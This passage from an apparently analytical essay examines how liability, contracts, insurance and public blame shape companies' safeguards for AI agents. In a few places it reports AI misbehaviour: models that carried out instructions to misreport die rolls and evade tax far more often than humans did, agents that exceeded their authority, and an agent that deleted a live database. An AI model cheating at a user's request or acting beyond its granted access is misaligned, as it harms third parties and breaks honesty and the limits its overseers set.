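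The norm effect need not distort incentives. People who blame whoever broke a rule are doing roughly what negligence law does, and the threat of such blame can make several parties careful at once. But this works only if the harm prevented by obeying the rule outweighs the burden of obeying it, and if whoever assigns the blame can tell who obeyed. Shavell assumes for simplicity that courts can tell. They may have a lot of trouble doing so with an AI agent, because they would need to know what the agent could access and what it asked before acting.

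Even a rule that requires exactly the right amount of care gives a company no reason to use agents less, because a company that obeys it pays nothing for the remaining risk. In Shavell's example, drivers take care but drive too much. Suppose a deployer would gain $8,000 a year from letting an agent manage other people's records, a careful set-up costs $6,000, and the owners of the records would still lose $10,000 a year on average. The deployer would go ahead because it would make $2,000. Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful, would stop it, but the owners would then have less reason to limit how many records they put at risk. Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of care and the right amount of activity.

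### Safeguards for show

Blame based on norms rewards companies for conduct that observers recognise as good, which may not prevent accidents. Suppose the developer in the first example expects to bear 70% of any loss. The confirmation step would cost $6,000 and save it $7,000, so it would add the step. But for $500 a year it could instead display a warning that tells users to check every command. Nobody reads the warning, so it prevents nothing, but jurors lower the developer's share to 40% because the user broke the rule it set.

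The warning saves the developer $6,000. With the warning in place, the confirmation step would save only another $4,000, so the step is no longer worth its cost. The developer buys only the warning, and the chance of losing the records stays at 2%.

We don't know how well this would work on real jurors. But Güver and Kneer's participants held it against a man whose cigarette started a fire that he wasn't wearing a green cap, as a rule required, so even a pointless rule might help a company shift blame to its customers. If so, a developer in an argument over blame would benefit most from rules that customers tend to break, even though rules they can keep are more useful for safety.

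If people assign blame based only on whether the user clicked "approve", frequent routine prompts protect the developer as much as a rare, specific one does, and the routine prompts take less design work.

The same mechanism can favour a safeguard that works, such as tight access. In the worked example of Icard and colleagues' model, the deployer, as grantor, scored 0.19 and the agent 0.99 when only the agent's act was abnormal. Both scored 0.91 when the grant was abnormal too. If jurors divided damages in proportion to these scores and the developer paid the agent's part, an abnormal grant would raise the deployer's share from 16% to 50%.

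Suppose the deployer could halve the 2% risk by spending $3,000 a year on narrower tokens. With a 16% share, it would save about $1,600, so it wouldn't bother. With a 50% share, it would save $5,000. (It would save even more if the narrower tokens also brought its share back down.) So a deployer that ignored the danger last year might tighten access this year, even if neither the law nor the agents have changed, because enough people have read about cases like PocketOS to find it strange that a powerful token was left in an open file.

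### Who the contracts make responsible

AI companies can write the rules into their terms of service before jurors decide what is normal. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for what agents do on their behalf and must supervise the agents as closely as the task requires, including by setting limits and reviewing actions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms, dates these duties to 30 September. An AWS policy makes customers and their end users responsible for actions taken through AWS's AI services, and for failures to act.

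Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all actions that Claude takes for them and should not rely on any action without independently confirming it. This is hard to follow with an agent, since people use agents largely to avoid checking every step. In the pen experiments, people still tended to name the professor as the cause when all professors took pens. A user who skips the required check could therefore still look like the cause of a harm, even if nearly every user skips it.

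Under a more specific clause in Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a user who turns on automatic execution, which lets the software run code without a person's approval, accepts all the risks, including data loss. Cursor also promises in the clause to label the feature clearly. Someone who removes a safeguard by turning on a clearly labelled feature can understand that choice, so this clause gives a better reason to hold them responsible than a general duty to check everything.

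Cursor and Anthropic's consumer service also cap a customer's recovery at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $200 a month could recover at most $1,200. In the example above, the developer would then expect to pay that customer no more than $24 a year, and the $6,000 confirmation step would save it $12. If the cap holds, the developer would pay about the same whether a jury assigned it 30% or 90% of the fault.

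The caps don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the car rental businesses that lost their bookings. But Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover claims that arise from their use of the service, so a user could still end up paying for a stranger's claim. Both companies acknowledge that some jurisdictions restrict such caps, and large customers may have separate contracts.

Shavell's model helps explain when terms like these do damage. If customers know how risky each seller is, they will pay more for a safer product, and sellers will take care even if they aren't liable. But suppose diners know only how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen properly can't charge more, because diners can't tell it from the others, so it has no reason to clean. In that case, Shavell argues, courts shouldn't accept the defence that customers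 knew the risk and took it.

Buyers of AI agents are probably more like the second group of diners. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, some combinations of model and software exceeded their authority more than twice as often as others. A buyer who knew these rates could choose a safer combination, but few buyers are likely to know them.

A contract can also reward customers for using safeguards. OpenAI promises some business customers that it will cover claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer disabled or ignored its safety features. The promise does not cover deleted databases, but a developer could similarly agree to pay for an agent's mistakes if the customer had left approvals on and used only access tokens with narrow permissions. That would give the customer a reason to be careful and the developer a reason to make those safeguards work.

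### Letting someone else decide

People can also avoid blame by handing over the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game for money in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second, who gained as much from the unfair split. One of the other two could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the rest.

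| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating removed more than two thirds of the first player's punishment. The students seem to have expected this, since 56% of first players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Only about 35 people played the first role in each of these two versions, but when another version repeated the game ten times, delegation rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

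The third row comes from a separate version in which the first player could delegate only to a die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. In that version, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points, so using a die removed only about a third of the punishment. An AI agent is somewhere between the die and the second player, since it makes something like a choice but has no money to lose. A company can shift more blame to an AI agent if people treat it as a decision-maker than if they treat it as a die.

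The second player can attract blame even with little real power. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) used a similar game in which the second player could choose only between two unfair splits, and delegating still reduced the first player's punishment. Early results in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (Merz and Terrucha) suggest that people punished humans and AIs about equally when an outcome was unintended.

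A related danger is that people may ask an AI for things they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people between one and six cents for each die roll they reported, with higher numbers earning more. Nobody checked the rolls. About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

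- about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number;
- about 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the machine;
- about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The last figure may overstate people's dishonesty, because it counts anyone who moved the dial even one notch from accuracy as cheating. But when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead, they still found that people asked for more cheating if they didn't have to request it explicitly.

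Vagueness may also reduce blame from others, as it did for Henry in the bank story when he asked only for quick money. A deployer who tells an agent to cut costs and doesn't ask how could therefore feel less guilty and also receive less of the blame. Neither experiment studied companies, so this is an inference. It doesn't depend on people asking worse things of machines than of humans. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between what they asked of humans and of AIs in the die task, and only a small one in a task about evading tax.

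The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these rates may not apply to current agents.

To stop the cheating, Köbis and colleagues gave the models either a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting die rolls. In the die task, three of the four models still usually cheated unless the researchers added the ban to the end of the user's request. A general statement of values takes a company much less work than specific bans, because it can write one and use it everywhere. If the public gives equal credit for both, the company has little reason to do the extra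 work, and its safeguards may be mostly for show.

### Where liability does not reach

A company can't lose more than it has. If the developer in the first example owns only $300,000, it will pay at most that much after an accident, even if a court holds it liable for the full $1,000,000. The confirmation step then saves it just $3,000 a year on average, so it won't spend $6,000 on it. The step would save the developer more than it costs only if the developer had more than $600,000 in assets. Economists, including Shavell (2008) in *Liability for accidents*, call this the judgment-proof problem. Joint and several liability can help the victim by making a richer company pay, but it doesn't increase the amount the poorer company can lose.

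Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that liability creates weaker incentives to prevent harm when the responsible party can't pay in full or may never be sued. Regulators, however, often know too little about the risks, and he finds that using both liability and regulation is generally best. A regulator could require the confirmation step whatever the developer's assets, but it would first have to know that the step works.

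Insurance can strengthen or weaken a company's reasons to be careful. If an insurer can check for the confirmation step and charges companies that have it $10,000 less, even a company with few assets will add it. If the insurer can't check and charges everyone the same, an insured company gains nothing from the step. If the insurer won't cover AI at all, a rich company bears its own losses and so has a strong reason to be careful, while a poor one may go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing.

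Insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. According to the law firm Fenwick, earlier policies often covered it without mentioning it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording, introduced an exclusion for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes it as optional wording for general liability policies, which cover claims such as injury and property damage. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use ISO's exclusions. It is still unclear how many insurers will adopt them. A lawyer told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption but that insurers were still deciding.

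Some insurers write their own exclusions, and a speaker quoted in Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* warned that these could exclude "any loss where AI played a role". An insurer could use such wording to refuse a claim like PocketOS's even if everyone agreed that the token was the main cause, because the agent also made a difference. Under a narrower exclusion, for losses that AI "caused", the payout would depend on which cause was selected, so the insured company would have a reason to call the accident user error and the insurer to blame the AI.

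A company can also lose customers after an accident, even without a lawsuit, and no liability cap limits that loss. But this encourages safety only if people blame the particular company. If they conclude that "AI" deleted the database, some may trust all agents less, and careful developers lose customers along with careless ones. Developers are then in the same position as Shavell's restaurants, where nobody profits from having a cleaner kitchen. Naming the model, the product and the missing safeguard would encourage safety more than blaming AI in general.

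### What companies did after the blame

None of the experiments on causal judgment tracked a company's safety spending, so the evidence that blame changes safeguards comes from individual cases. In the clearest case, Railway said in its *Changelog #0288* (2026), a week after the PocketOS deletion, that it had added the delay on API deletions after seeing an agent delete a live database. Abdelwahab added that Railway had also delayed backup deletion and would reconsider how it shows what access each token gives.

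The timing suggests that public criticism mattered. Railway already knew about the gap from another customer's loss earlier that month, but closed it only after Crane's post had spread. But a second loss within two weeks also gave the company a stronger reason to act than the first had, so it might have made the change even without the criticism. Railway put much of the blame on the token and the agent but still changed its own product, so it did not have to accept that it was the main cause to see that the fix was worth making.

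After public incidents, Replit also promised to separate development databases from live ones, and Amazon added new peer reviews. The companies announced these changes themselves, and their announcements don't establish how well the changes work.

A company that fears blame can shift responsibility to its customers by contract as easily as it can improve its safeguards. In June 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, announced terms that make customers responsible for what AI tools do on their accounts, including Vercel's own AI (*Updates to Legal Terms*, 2026). It explained that customers' settings determine what its AI may do, and that it can't tell afterwards which actions a customer knew about. Vercel does give customers some control through activity logs and access settings. It didn't mention any accident, so there is no evidence that it was reacting to one.

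Broader studies measure what companies say more than what they fix. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors. In 1,049 cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and it later did so in only 99. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add a disclosure specific to the incident. For example, in 2022, after a fatal crash, Tesla mentioned its Full Self-Driving feature by name. A company may disclose a risk without fixing the product, and it may also fix the product without telling investors. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the 48 cases in the AI Incident Database in which someone allegedly responsible had formally responded. Such responses can describe steps to prevent another accident, but they don't have to.

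A better test would use flaws that several companies share. When an agent causes a widely reported loss through one company's product, researchers could record whom the press and public blamed in the first week, then check when each company with the same flaw fixed it. If the other companies fixed it as quickly as the blamed one, they were probably learning from the accident, but if only the blamed company fixed it quickly, it was probably responding to the blame.
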